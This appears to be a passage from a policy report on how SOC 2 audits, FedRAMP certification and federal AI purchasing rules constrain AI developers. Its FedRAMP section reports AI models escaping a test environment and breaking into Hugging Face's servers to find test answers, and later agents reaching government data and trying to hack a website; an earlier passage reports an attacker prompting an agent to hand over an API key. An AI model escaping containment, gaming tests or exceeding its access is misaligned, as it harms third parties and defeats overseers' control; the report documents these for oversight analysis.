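| Mistral | Type 2 | Not stated on its help page | API on sale since December 2023; date of first report not public |
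| Meta | None known for its AI models | None | Buyers mostly run its Llama models on their own or a cloud provider's machines |

The details for OpenAI come from its *Product compliance status* (2026), which it updated in July. Anthropic lists its reports on a help page that applies only to commercial products, and Mistral sends copies on request. xAI shows its report only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

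A SOC 2 report seems to matter most when a developer wants to sell an assistant to whole companies. OpenAI and xAI both advertised SOC 2 compliance on the day they launched such a product, but it is unclear whether either had a report when it first sold API access to programmers. Techzine's *Is Grok enterprise ready?* treats compliance at xAI's launch as a requirement for entering the market and not much of a selling point. SOC 2 compliance seems to be a minimum condition for selling business assistants, though no authority has imposed that condition.

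Meta can more easily do without a SOC 2 report because anyone can download many of its models. If a bank runs Llama on Amazon's cloud, the bank sends its questions about data to Amazon rather than Meta, and Amazon answers them with its own report. Google was already a large supplier of cloud services to businesses, so it could add AI products to its existing audit programme.

### Consumer products, training and internal use

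OpenAI's list contains no consumer plan, so the scope excludes the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT with a personal account. OpenAI does hold a certificate that covers consumer products under ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard that some buyers also accept. Anthropic handles its consumer plans on a separate page. The audit's promises rest partly on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which exclude consumer use, so individual subscribers never sign that contract.

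Consumers may still get some of the benefit. Background checks, laptop encryption and central sign-in apply to a company's staff, and a company would gain little by limiting them to those who work on business products. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places Claude for Enterprise and Anthropic's API in a "production environment" that auditors have assessed. If Anthropic's consumer products run in the same environment, they share many of its protections, but the certificate doesn't show whether they do.

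xAI gives a clearer view of the overlap. In xAI's *Introducing Grok Business and Grok Enterprise* (2025), a diagram shows that business customers by default use "the shared consumer stack", meaning the same systems that serve individual users. Only customers who buy an add-on, Enterprise Vault, get isolated storage and their own encryption keys. xAI's questionnaire answers also cover grok.com, its main public website, whereas OpenAI's cover only products for organisations.

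This complicates the first section's hypothesis that conditions on data mostly stay inside the products that buyers use. They can stay there if a company runs separate systems for each market. But xAI seems to have found it cheaper to run one system, so a control that an auditor demanded for business data would probably protect consumers' data too. The enforceable promise still covers only business buyers. Consumers can't read the report and have no contract in which xAI commits to keeping the controls.

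SOC 2 audits cover training runs and internal use of models less directly, and OpenAI's scope list names neither. A developer's most capable model may spend months on research computers that belong to no product before any customer can use it. An intruder could steal the model from those computers without touching the systems in the report. Some company-wide staff controls would still apply, and a developer could choose to include its research systems in the audit. But a buyer concerned only about its own data has no reason to insist on that, since its data never reaches those systems.

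### What changed because buyers asked

The best evidence that buyers have changed developers is in the products. Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* page has a section headed "Made to pass security review". It lists single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their employer's account, role-based permissions, audit logs and spending controls, as well as retention controls and a monitoring feed that come only with Claude Enterprise. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Expands Claude Compliance API With 28 Enterprise Security Integrations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic added 28 integrations with security companies' software, so that a customer's security team can see what employees do with Claude. In August 2026 xAI added a section for large customers to its API page, which includes SOC 2, zero data retention and a choice of storage region, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website*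 (2026).

Developers probably built most of these features only because organisations asked for them. A person with a free account has no use for role-based permissions, for example. These features are also a separate offering almost by definition, and several give the buyer control over its own employees without changing how the developer behaves.

Changes inside the developers are harder to document. In April 2025, Mistral advertised for a security officer with a strong focus on certification under ISO 27001, an international security standard that buyers often accept alongside SOC 2. The job might not have existed without the certificate, or might have had a different description. Mistral was also growing fast and would have needed security staff anyway.

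METR has written about its security both before and after things went wrong. In February, METR (2026) described the measures that contributed to its SOC 2 report. Staff can sign in only with FIDO2, which protects against stolen passwords, and they use code names for unreleased models even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer. METR doesn't say which of these measures it adopted for the audit. Developers that lend out unreleased models would want them in any case.

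The next month, an attacker stole METR's API key for public models (METR, 2026). A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server with an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app disabled its login page, and the attacker found the server and prompted an agent to hand over the key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. In May, METR learned from an outside researcher that a bug in its public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data, including some from private models. METR found no sign that attackers had used the bug.

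The SOC 2 report had little to do with the March theft. The auditor had examined the design of a production platform as of one day in August 2025, and the server was a researcher's own, outside the audit's scope. The audited barriers may have helped, since METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed in either incident. But METR says the incidents led it to restrict the use of its credentials on outside machines, require a security review before researchers put apps online, set up alerts for unusual use of keys, and hire a security lead. These changes look bigger than any METR credits to the audit.

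### The allegations against Delve

A clean opinion is only as reliable as the audit behind it, and the company being audited chooses and pays the accountant. Many companies now also pay for a compliance platform, software that gathers evidence from their systems and organises it for the auditor. METR uses one called Vanta. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold another.

In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company Delve of producing fake evidence, writing conclusions that audit firms merely signed, and skipping major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. Much of the writer's evidence came from a spreadsheet, exposed online in late 2025, that linked to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* puts the count at 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them type 2. According to that account, the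 drafts already contained conclusions and test results, and customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that could include several certificates.

WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* counts 493 of the 494 reports as nearly identical, down to a shared typo. Inc. reported that Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. That plausibly explains some of the overlap, since auditors use set wording for the opinion and many small software companies have similar controls. It explains much less about the test results. A type 2 report is valuable because someone tested a particular company over a particular period, and a template can't contain those findings in advance.

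The consequences came mostly from Delve's business partners. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties, and a class action followed. Several clients, including the AI app-builder Lovable, announced that they were moving to rival platforms. LiteLLM, whose software connects companies to many different AI models, said in March that it would redo its audit. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* confirms that it did so with Vanta and an independent auditor, though the notice doesn't mention Delve. AICPA & CIMA's *System and Organization Controls* page directs accountants to guidance on the ethics of doing business with companies that sell SOC 2 tools. The claims against Delve are allegations, and the class action is not a finding of fraud.

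Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, argues that the case exposes a gap between what a document contains and what a vendor does. Chio runs a company that assesses vendors, so he stands to gain if buyers lose faith in the reports. Still, the episode is a problem for the view that an outside check is enough. Hundreds of companies may have shown buyers reports with little testing behind them, and the public learned of it only through a leak. Some buyers may have noticed and quietly asked for something better, but most probably checked only that a report existed and gave a favourable opinion.

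Buyers now have more reason to read SOC 2 reports closely. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on a flawed report may be legally liable for it. The bank in the example could look up the accounting firm's licence and read the tests in a few hours. It would also have reason to be suspicious of a type 2 report that arrives before its audit period could have ended.

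### Do the audits prevent breaches?

No published study seems to have measured whether SOC 2 reports reduce breaches, and such a study would be difficult. The reports are confidential, so researchers can't easily tell which companies have one or what it covers. Nearly every sizeable supplier to businesses has one, which leaves few similar companies without one for comparison. Companies that need a report also probably hold more data worth stealing, which would skew the comparison.

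The closest evidence comes from American hospitals. *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic health records, which include an analysis of security risks, with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how breaches changed over time. Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not keep improving the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose in the short term and fell later, possibly because hospitals got better at noticing them before they got better at preventing them. The study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

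The hospitals attested to their own security, and testing by an accountant might improve it more. The result still suggests that preparing for an assessment can improve security for a while, especially at organisations that started out behind. A large AI developer with an experienced security team is less likely to be behind than a start-up buying its first report.

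## FedRAMP authorization of AI services

A US bank that wants evidence about a cloud supplier asks for a SOC 2 report. A federal agency looks for authorization from FedRAMP, which GSA runs, and a company without it generally can't sell cloud services to agencies. The two checks overlap, and FedRAMP encouraged companies that already had a SOC 2 type 2 report to join the first trial of its faster process. The main difference is that a company writes its own controls for SOC 2, whereas FedRAMP sets the same requirements for everyone.

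### What FedRAMP assesses

In the traditional process, a cloud company first chooses an impact level, Low, Moderate or High, according to how much harm would follow if someone stole, altered or blocked the government's data. Moderate covers sensitive information that is not classified. The level determines how many security controls the company needs from NIST's catalogue, and the company describes in writing how it meets each one. It then hires an independent assessor to test them. An agency official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each makes its own decision. The company then continues security monitoring every month, and an assessor returns every year.

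People have long used "authorization" for both FedRAMP's approval and an agency's. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now calls its own approval "certification" to distinguish it from an agency's "authorization to operate". OpenAI and many reporters still call FedRAMP's approval "authorization".

FedRAMP assesses only security. Agencies must judge for themselves whether a product is good or suits their work, as IoT World Today's *Federal framework prioritizes emerging tech for government use* noted when FedRAMP first gave priority to AI.

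FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), from a preview of this year's rules, bars agencies from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need". The rule lets a supplier prepare once for the whole government, but it leaves a cautious agency little room to ask for more. The rule is about security requirements, so an agency could probably still ask a developer whether its model helps people make weapons, but FedRAMP's evidence wouldn't answer that question.

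### How AI services got into the queue

OMB set up FedRAMP by memorandum in December 2011, when the Obama administration was urging agencies to move to the cloud. Congress wrote the program into law at the end of 2022, requiring GSA to help agencies reuse each other's security assessments and to find ways of automating them. In July 2024 OMB replaced its old guidance with memorandum M-24-15. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* lists its goals, including that FedRAMP should not push cloud companies into building separate products for the government.

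Agencies first got generative AI largely through clouds that FedRAMP had already authorized. For example, an agency installs and manages ChatGPT Gov in its own space on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In such arrangements, the cloud company answers most of the security questions, and the developer can reach federal users without getting its own FedRAMP authorization.

FedRAMP opened a priority route for generative AI in June 2024, under an executive order by President Biden. It covered chat services, coding tools, image generators and general-purpose APIs, and GSA expected to prioritize up to twelve services at first, according to *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) required a service to score three points for demand. A current federal customer was worth one point, an authorized cloud service that used the product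 half a point, and a potential customer a quarter. Each service needed at least one current federal customer.

The 2024 route came closer than any later version to asking for a safety document. A draft had required benchmark scores, but FedRAMP decided that these would go out of date too quickly. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *FedRAMP finalizes emerging technology prioritization framework*, companies could instead send links to their system cards, which FedRAMP calls model cards. FedRAMP said the cards would make a model's training data, limitations and risks more transparent, but it used them only to confirm that a service was the kind of AI on its list, so a card disclosing alarming test results would have served that purpose equally well.

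In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers urgently asked FedRAMP to put AI assistants first. FedRAMP (2025) published new criteria within a week. A service now had to meet all five:

- It had to include features that large organisations expect, such as single sign-on, role-based permissions and usage analytics.
- It had to keep customers' data separate and protected. If a model learned from a customer's data, the results could not leave that customer's environment without permission.
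- At least five large agencies had to want it, or the council had to recommend it.
- It had to be on sale through GSA's main schedule of contracts.
- The company had to be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP's new process, called 20x, within two months.

None of these concerns how a model behaves or what it could help a user do. The second mentions training, but its purpose is to protect the customer's data. The first closely resembles the features developers had already built for corporate buyers. GSA conceded in its announcement that focusing on AI would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects.

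### The faster process and its indicators

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. Under the older process, a company writes hundreds of descriptions of its controls. Under 20x, it shows that it achieves particular security outcomes, which FedRAMP calls key security indicators, using evidence that its systems produce automatically as far as possible. For example, a company that might once have described its password policy in a paragraph now has to show that users sign in by a method that resists phishing.

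The first trial was for Low-level services that ran on clouds FedRAMP had already authorized (FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2025)). A later pilot version had 63 indicators, according to AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators*. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), in force since June 2026, has 46 indicators under ten themes.

| Theme | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
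| Cybersecurity education | 1 | Checks that staff training works |
| Change management | 4 | Automated testing of changes |
| Cloud architecture | 8 | Limits on network traffic in and out |
| Identity and access | 6 | Sign-in without passwords where feasible |
| Incident response | 3 | Reports on lessons from each incident |
| Monitoring and logging | 5 | Central logs that resist tampering |
| Policy and inventory | 5 | Evidence of executives' support for security |
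| Recovery planning | 4 | Tests of recovery after a failure |
| Supply chain risk | 2 | Monitoring of outside software for flaws |
| Service configuration | 8 | Encryption and regular replacement of keys |

None of the 46 indicators mentions an AI model. A company can satisfy them all without running frontier safety tests, publishing a system card or having a frontier safety framework, and none of them covers what a model should refuse to do.

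A few indicators could still help with AI risks. Limits on network traffic and on what automated accounts can reach would restrict a misbehaving AI agent as well as a human intruder. As with SOC 2, the security controls also protect the model's files if the company stores them in the system under assessment. The indicator on testing changes comes closest to covering the model itself, since a new model is a change to the service. But a company can meet it by testing that the update works and leaves the service secure, without testing whether the new model is better at writing malware.

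FedRAMP intends to revise its rules every year to account for new threats, so it could add an indicator about models without a new law. In 2026 it reorganised its levels into four classes. Class A is a new entry stage for companies that plan to seek a higher class, and B, C and D replace Low, Moderate and High. Class C is for services that a whole agency might use (Bennet (2026), in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). The older process closes in June 2027. None of the four classes is specific to AI, and FedRAMP assesses a chatbot against the same indicators as a payroll service.

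### OpenAI and Perplexity

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the 2025 priority list, and OpenAI planned to finish the Low level by early November. FedRAMP's marketplace gives a certification date of 9 January 2026, nearly five months after the service joined the priority list in August. This was probably the Low certification, because OpenAI did not announce Moderate until 27 April. A 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025 may account for some of the delay.

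OpenAI (2026) describes the work in general terms. Its security and engineering teams implemented the indicators, collected and validated evidence, prepared assessment materials and went through rounds of review. The company also had to define which systems the assessment covered and which security duties fall to the agency. Agencies can examine the results on OpenAI's trust portal. The announcement doesn't name a control that OpenAI lacked before it applied, so it is hard to tell what FedRAMP changed and what it only documented. A GSA official promoting 20x said the process suits companies that already follow "industry best-practices", which suggests that much of the work was documentation.

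OpenAI built a government version of its product that, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, has extra access restrictions and fewer features. Programmers must send every API request to a dedicated government address. ChatGPT searches a stored copy of the web instead of the live one, so its results may be out of date. Organisations can't convert an ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise workspace and have to move their users to a new one.

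FedRAMP certification is a minimum condition for OneGov, the GSA programme that sells technology to agencies at a discount. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (September 2026) gives eligible governments free licences, which normally cost $15 per user per month, and half-price usage. At those prices OpenAI probably makes little profit from federal sales for now, so it seems to have met FedRAMP's conditions for the sake of later business or its standing with the government.

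At the end of October 2026 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first company to earn a Class C certification under the full 2026 rules; OpenAI's Class C dates from the pilot. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reports that GSA and the Department of Agriculture can now use Perplexity's service, including live web search, which OpenAI's government version lacks. FedRAMP therefore doesn't rule out live search, and OpenAI's decision to leave it out looks more like a choice about what to have assessed first. Google's Gemini for Government has a pilot certification at Class B, and nearly 100 other products, including one from Anthropic, have started the process.

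It is hard to tell how much agencies rely on any of these certifications. OpenAI's marketplace listing shows one agency authorization. FedRAMP believes the pilot products are already widely used but says it lacks the data to show this.

### New models under an old authorization

In August 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* reported that agencies had access to GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest family of models, weeks after one of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, to test how well they could exploit software flaws. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it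 compromised customers' data, according to MeriTalk.

The timeline is less damning than the report suggests, because federal agencies got GPT-5.6 before the public knew about the intrusion, and possibly before it happened. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, and a spokesperson said that federal customers got it a day later. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. The Department of Health and Human Services is a harder case, because it gave its staff access in late July, around or after OpenAI's disclosure.

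FedRAMP almost certainly didn't review GPT-5.6 before agencies could use it, because its rules don't require a review. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives adding a model to an approved AI service as an example of an "adaptive" change, provided that it doesn't expose federal data to new services. A company makes such a change first and tells its agency customers and FedRAMP within ten business days, the same deadline as in the pilot version of the rule. Nextgov/FCW's sources also said that the new models came under OpenAI's existing certification.

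Until recently, an agency official had to approve the addition of a model in advance, and an assessor tested the result. This older process, which FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* preserves for reference, also classed adding a model as an adaptive change. *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explains that notification lowers the burden on agencies and gets them new capabilities "without undue delay". The old approval would have given officials time to ask questions about GPT-5.6, but it too was a check on the security of the service, so they could have approved the model without learning anything about its hacking ability.

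OpenAI's notice would have been due on 24 July, three days after the company linked its models to the attack. The notice has to summarise any new risks from the change. It is debatable whether a break-out from OpenAI's research systems counts as a risk to the certified service, where the models run with their usual safeguards. Companies usually email these notices to their agency customers and store copies securely, so outsiders can't see how OpenAI answered that question.

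The government did review the model, but outside FedRAMP. DW (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the launch in June while US officials assessed the security risks, and that the White House cleared it after technical testing. That review concerned the model's release to the general public, and agencies got access as a result of that release.

Nextgov/FCW's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) reports that FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, addressed the attack at a conference for suppliers on 23 July. He said of companies that can't fix dangerous flaws within days, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace." FedRAMP expects companies to start reducing the risk from the most serious internet-facing flaws within two or four days, depending on the potential harm. Waterman directed his warning at companies that an AI might attack and treated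 the episode as a reason for faster patching, but he announced no new enforcement. FedRAMP can require a company to get its changes approved in advance as part of a formal corrective plan, but there is no public sign that it did so with OpenAI.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, reported a September disclosure that OpenAI's agents had reached government systems directly. The disclosure exposed another limit of FedRAMP, which protects the data an agency puts into OpenAI's service but has no rule about what OpenAI's models might do to the agency's own website.

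### The Microsoft approval

FedRAMP assesses only security, and its judgement there has also come into question. A March 2026 ProPublica investigation, *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026), examined Government Community Cloud High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data. FedRAMP's reviewers said that Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protects data as it moves between servers. An internal report from late 2024 cited a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" and noted that reviewers were not confident in their assessment of the system. The investigation's title quotes one reviewer's view of the paperwork.

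FedRAMP authorized a Microsoft cloud product even though its reviewers couldn't tell whether it was secure. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes ProPublica's report that FedRAMP attached a kind of "buyer beware" notice for agencies. Being unable to tell whether a product is secure is different from finding it insecure, but agencies that rely on FedRAMP's approval need to know whether it is secure.

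The investigation also criticised the independent assessors because the companies they assess hire and pay them, as with SOC 2 auditors. Two of Microsoft's assessors, Kratos and Coalfire, privately told FedRAMP that they hadn't had full access to security information. The assessors deserve credit for raising the problem while Microsoft was paying them, but it is a bad sign for the system that they felt they had to do so privately. FedRAMP put Kratos under a corrective plan, and Kratos maintained that the product met the requirements.

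An earlier ProPublica report on Microsoft's work for the Defense Department shows how an assessor can see things that federal officials don't. The report concerned "escorts", staff who supervise engineers the government hasn't screened. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the arrangement to the assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Microsoft's security plan doesn't mention a demonstration. Kratos replied that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately", but didn't say whether Microsoft's were. A former Microsoft employee compared Microsoft's role in FedRAMP assessments to "leading the witness".

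*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) applied these findings to AI, and GSA defended FedRAMP in reply. The strongest argument for FedRAMP is that 20x changes the evidence. Reviewers of the Microsoft product struggled with documents, and a company would find it harder to explain away the result of an automated check that a setting is on. However, the company still operates the systems that produce the evidence and still pays the assessor. FedRAMP also has less capacity to verify the evidence, even as it seeks to certify thousands of products. Dudley and Burke report that the Trump administration's cuts reduced its budget to $10 million and that agencies often lack the staff for thorough reviews of their own.

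FedRAMP does punish some failures. In the summer of 2026 it tested whether companies respond to messages sent to their security inboxes. FedRAMP (2026) named those that failed, including a subsidiary of the consulting firm Accenture, and told them it would revoke their certifications on 5 August unless they sent a plan to fix the problem. These failures were easy to prove, and the companies were easier to replace than Microsoft. Agencies, including the Justice Department, were already using the Microsoft product by the time reviewers gave their verdict on it. OpenAI may soon be in a similar position to Microsoft, because its free licences are spreading through agencies that would object to losing them.

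### Whether the ordinary product changed

OpenAI's commercial products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, remained outside the certification. The company's July 2026 compliance table lists FedRAMP only for the government versions of ChatGPT and the API. OMB's memorandum was meant to avoid such separate government offerings.

OpenAI has said that it wants to narrow the gap between the commercial and government versions of ChatGPT. It proposes to add commercial features to the government version, which would not improve commercial customers' security. Those customers may still have benefited from OpenAI's preparation for FedRAMP. The government version is a configuration of ChatGPT Enterprise, so the two probably share a good deal of code, and a flaw found during that preparation would be worth fixing in both. OpenAI hasn't published an example of such a fix.

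The models themselves are shared. Agencies get the latest family through the government version, and GPT-5.6 reached them one day after everyone else.

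## Federal AI purchasing rules, 2024 to 2026

FedRAMP covers the security of cloud services but mostly not the AI models inside them. The federal rules that cover models are newer and less settled. In under fifteen months, OMB issued three memoranda on buying AI. The Energy Department turned the latest one into a contract clause, and GSA arrived at its own clause on the third version.

OMB's memoranda are instructions to agencies, so they don't by themselves bind developers. A developer becomes bound when the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages its contract, includes a matching term.

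### The 2024 memorandum and its testing terms

In October 2024, President Biden's OMB director issued memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), which set detailed terms for buying AI. Its strictest terms applied to AI that could affect people's rights or safety.

For those uses, an agency had to obtain the information it needed to monitor the system. It also had to consider asking for eight specific kinds of information, including the system's performance for different demographic groups, the source and selection of the training data, and the version, capabilities and risk-reduction measures of any model inside a larger product.

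The testing terms required agencies to run independent evaluations on their own data and, where practicable, to keep that data from the vendor, which could otherwise tune its product to the test. The contract had to give the agency enough access and time to test the system in real conditions, unless the vendor regularly supplied its own results in enough detail for someone else to check them. No contract could stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a product or what it found.

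Young also suggested terms requiring vendors to meet a performance standard before deploying a new version, and to go back to the old version if the new one failed. Vendors were to let agencies review trained models. Contracts were to permanently ban vendors from training commercial models on an agency's data without its consent.

These terms had little time to affect developers. Agencies had to bring existing contracts for AI that affected rights or safety into line by 1 December 2024. For other AI, M-24-18 covered only renewals and invitations to bid from 23 March 2025 onwards, and the Trump administration replaced it eleven days later. Probably no developer changed its testing because of M-24-18, and nobody can now tell whether its terms would have worked with more time.

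### The 2025 replacement

OMB issued the replacement, M-25-22, on 3 April 2025 together with M-25-21, a memorandum on how agencies use AI. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, notes that the two memoranda cancelled the Biden administration's versions. It also describes the new priorities, which require buyers to favour AI tools developed in the United States, settle ownership terms, and stop vendors from training commercial products on government data without explicit permission.

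Under M-25-22, agencies should also consider asking vendors for updated disclosures whenever they add AI features to a product under contract, and GSA was to draft sample transparency terms for a shared repository. The special category is now "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health or critical infrastructure. Whether AI is high-impact depends on how the agency uses it, so a chatbot that could help someone make a weapon isn't high-impact if the agency uses it only to draft letters.

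### M-26-04 and the documents it requires

OMB wrote the third memorandum, M-26-04, to carry out a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy. A model must be truthful when users ask for facts, and it must not favour an ideology unless the user asks it to.

Since 11 December 2025, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, has required agencies to request four things whenever they invite offers for an LLM:

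- An acceptable use policy, in which the developer distinguishes proper from improper uses.
- A model, system or data card. These often summarise the training, the risks and mitigations the developer has identified, and the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests).
- Resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides.
- A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

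An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. It can request the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the results of bias tests. It can ask about red teaming for bias, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce biased output. It can also ask about training done abroad and changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign regulator. These extra requests should bear directly on the two principles, so an agency would need some other reason to ask for the results of a biological weapons test.

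Agencies should also avoid, "where practicable", requiring vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This is a retreat from M-24-18, under which agencies were supposed to be able to review trained models. The change is probably good for security, because every agency with a copy of the weights would be another place to steal them from, but it means an agency can examine the model only through whatever access the vendor provides.

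Vought acknowledges that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information it gets depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer" to cooperate. If the developer does not cooperate, the reseller may be able to provide only what is already on the developer's website.

Under the memorandum, agencies should make these requirements material to a vendor's eligibility and payment, and terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. They should also add the requirements to existing contracts, at the latest before extending them. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

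### The Energy Department's clause

The Energy Department put M-26-04 into contract language in May 2026. The clause makes payment conditional on complying with the two principles and the duty to provide documents. If a contractor falls short, the department can demand a corrective plan. If the contractor doesn't fix the problem in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure in the contractor's performance history.

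The clause also labels these duties material. A contractor accused under the False Claims Act would therefore find it harder to argue that a false account of its testing didn't matter, though the label alone doesn't settle the question in court.

Contractors must give advance written notice of material changes to a model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation that are reasonably likely to affect the factuality, neutrality or safety of its outputs. They must recheck compliance at least once a year. On request, they must also describe their safety policies and the "pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing performed". Unlike in M-26-04, this request isn't limited to bias. Of the federal terms covered here, this disclosure requirement comes closest to covering frontier safety testing.

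The contractor must pass the clause to subcontractors at every tier, replacing the government's officer with "Contractor Representatives". A developer three levels down would therefore have to give its red-teaming information to its immediate customer, which may know less than the government about what to ask. A large developer could refuse to sign, which would force the contractor to find another model or break its own contract.

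The clause applies only where AI is a predominant part of the purchase, and it leaves out the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories. The department says the policy is hard to apply to research and has promised further guidance. The exclusion is a large gap because these laboratories include the nuclear weapons laboratories, whose staff would be well placed to judge whether a model's red teaming had covered the right dangers.

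### GSA's drafts and the industry's objections

GSA published the first draft of its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026. The draft covered AI that contractors sold to the government or used on the job and, according to JD Supra (2026), also applied to the commercial AI companies that supplied GSA's contractors. Until the contract ended, agencies could have put the contractor's AI to "any lawful Government purpose" (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* connects the timing to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over very similar wording.

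The draft also required "American AI systems," a term that GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) took from M-25-22. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to the government, objected that companies often can't verify where an open-source model was developed. It argued that the rule would have excluded any product containing one, even if all the government's data stayed in a secure environment.

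GSA issued a revised draft on 17 June, took comments until 3 August, and posted the final text at the end of September.

| Topic | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI sold to the government or used to perform a contract | LLMs that process government data | LLM products that the government buys and uses with its data |
| Foreign models | Banned | Screened according to risk | Foreign-control terms remain, but contractors need not pass them down for fully open models or open-source components |
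| Suppliers bound | Contractors and the AI companies behind them | Developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Same duty without that allowance | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |

The June draft dropped the broad licence and added protections for contractors, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a violation before termination. In July, Robles (2026) reported in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors thought the draft was better but still wanted changes. The draft's neutrality requirements were stricter than before, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed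 out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft also applied to the whole supply chain, including companies that might have no contract with the prime contractor.

GSA received more than 75 comments. Palantir, a data analysis company with many government contracts, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Most other commenters wanted the duties to fall on other companies. The software trade group BSA asked GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers and leave out most companies that only provide services built on their models. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology firms, wanted to exempt developers that publish a model's weights and host nothing themselves. PSC (2026), a contractors' council, also said the duties were unworkable for those developers and asked for a phased start.

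Each of these requests is reasonable by itself. A company that rents access to a model can't say how the developer trained it, and a developer that has published its weights can't see what happens to a copy on an integrator's computers. But if GSA had granted all the requests, an agency using an open-weight model through a service provider might have had nobody answerable for the model.

GSA settled the matter according to where the data goes, and left the prime contractor responsible for the rest. It also gave industry much of what it wanted on neutrality. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" is gone from most of the text. Jessica Tillipman, who had criticised the earlier drafts, responded "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Contractors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request, because the executive order remains in force.

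GSA didn't concede every point. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had addressed the model's performance problems, but the final clause lets it suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect three weeks after GSA posted it, with no phased start.

### How the clause in force works

The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own regulation that the agency can use before a formal rulemaking and rescind without one. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, and GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts in November.

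The clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It is automatically removed from the contract if the agency doesn't need or use the LLM part of a product, or if the contractor uses the LLM only on internal systems.

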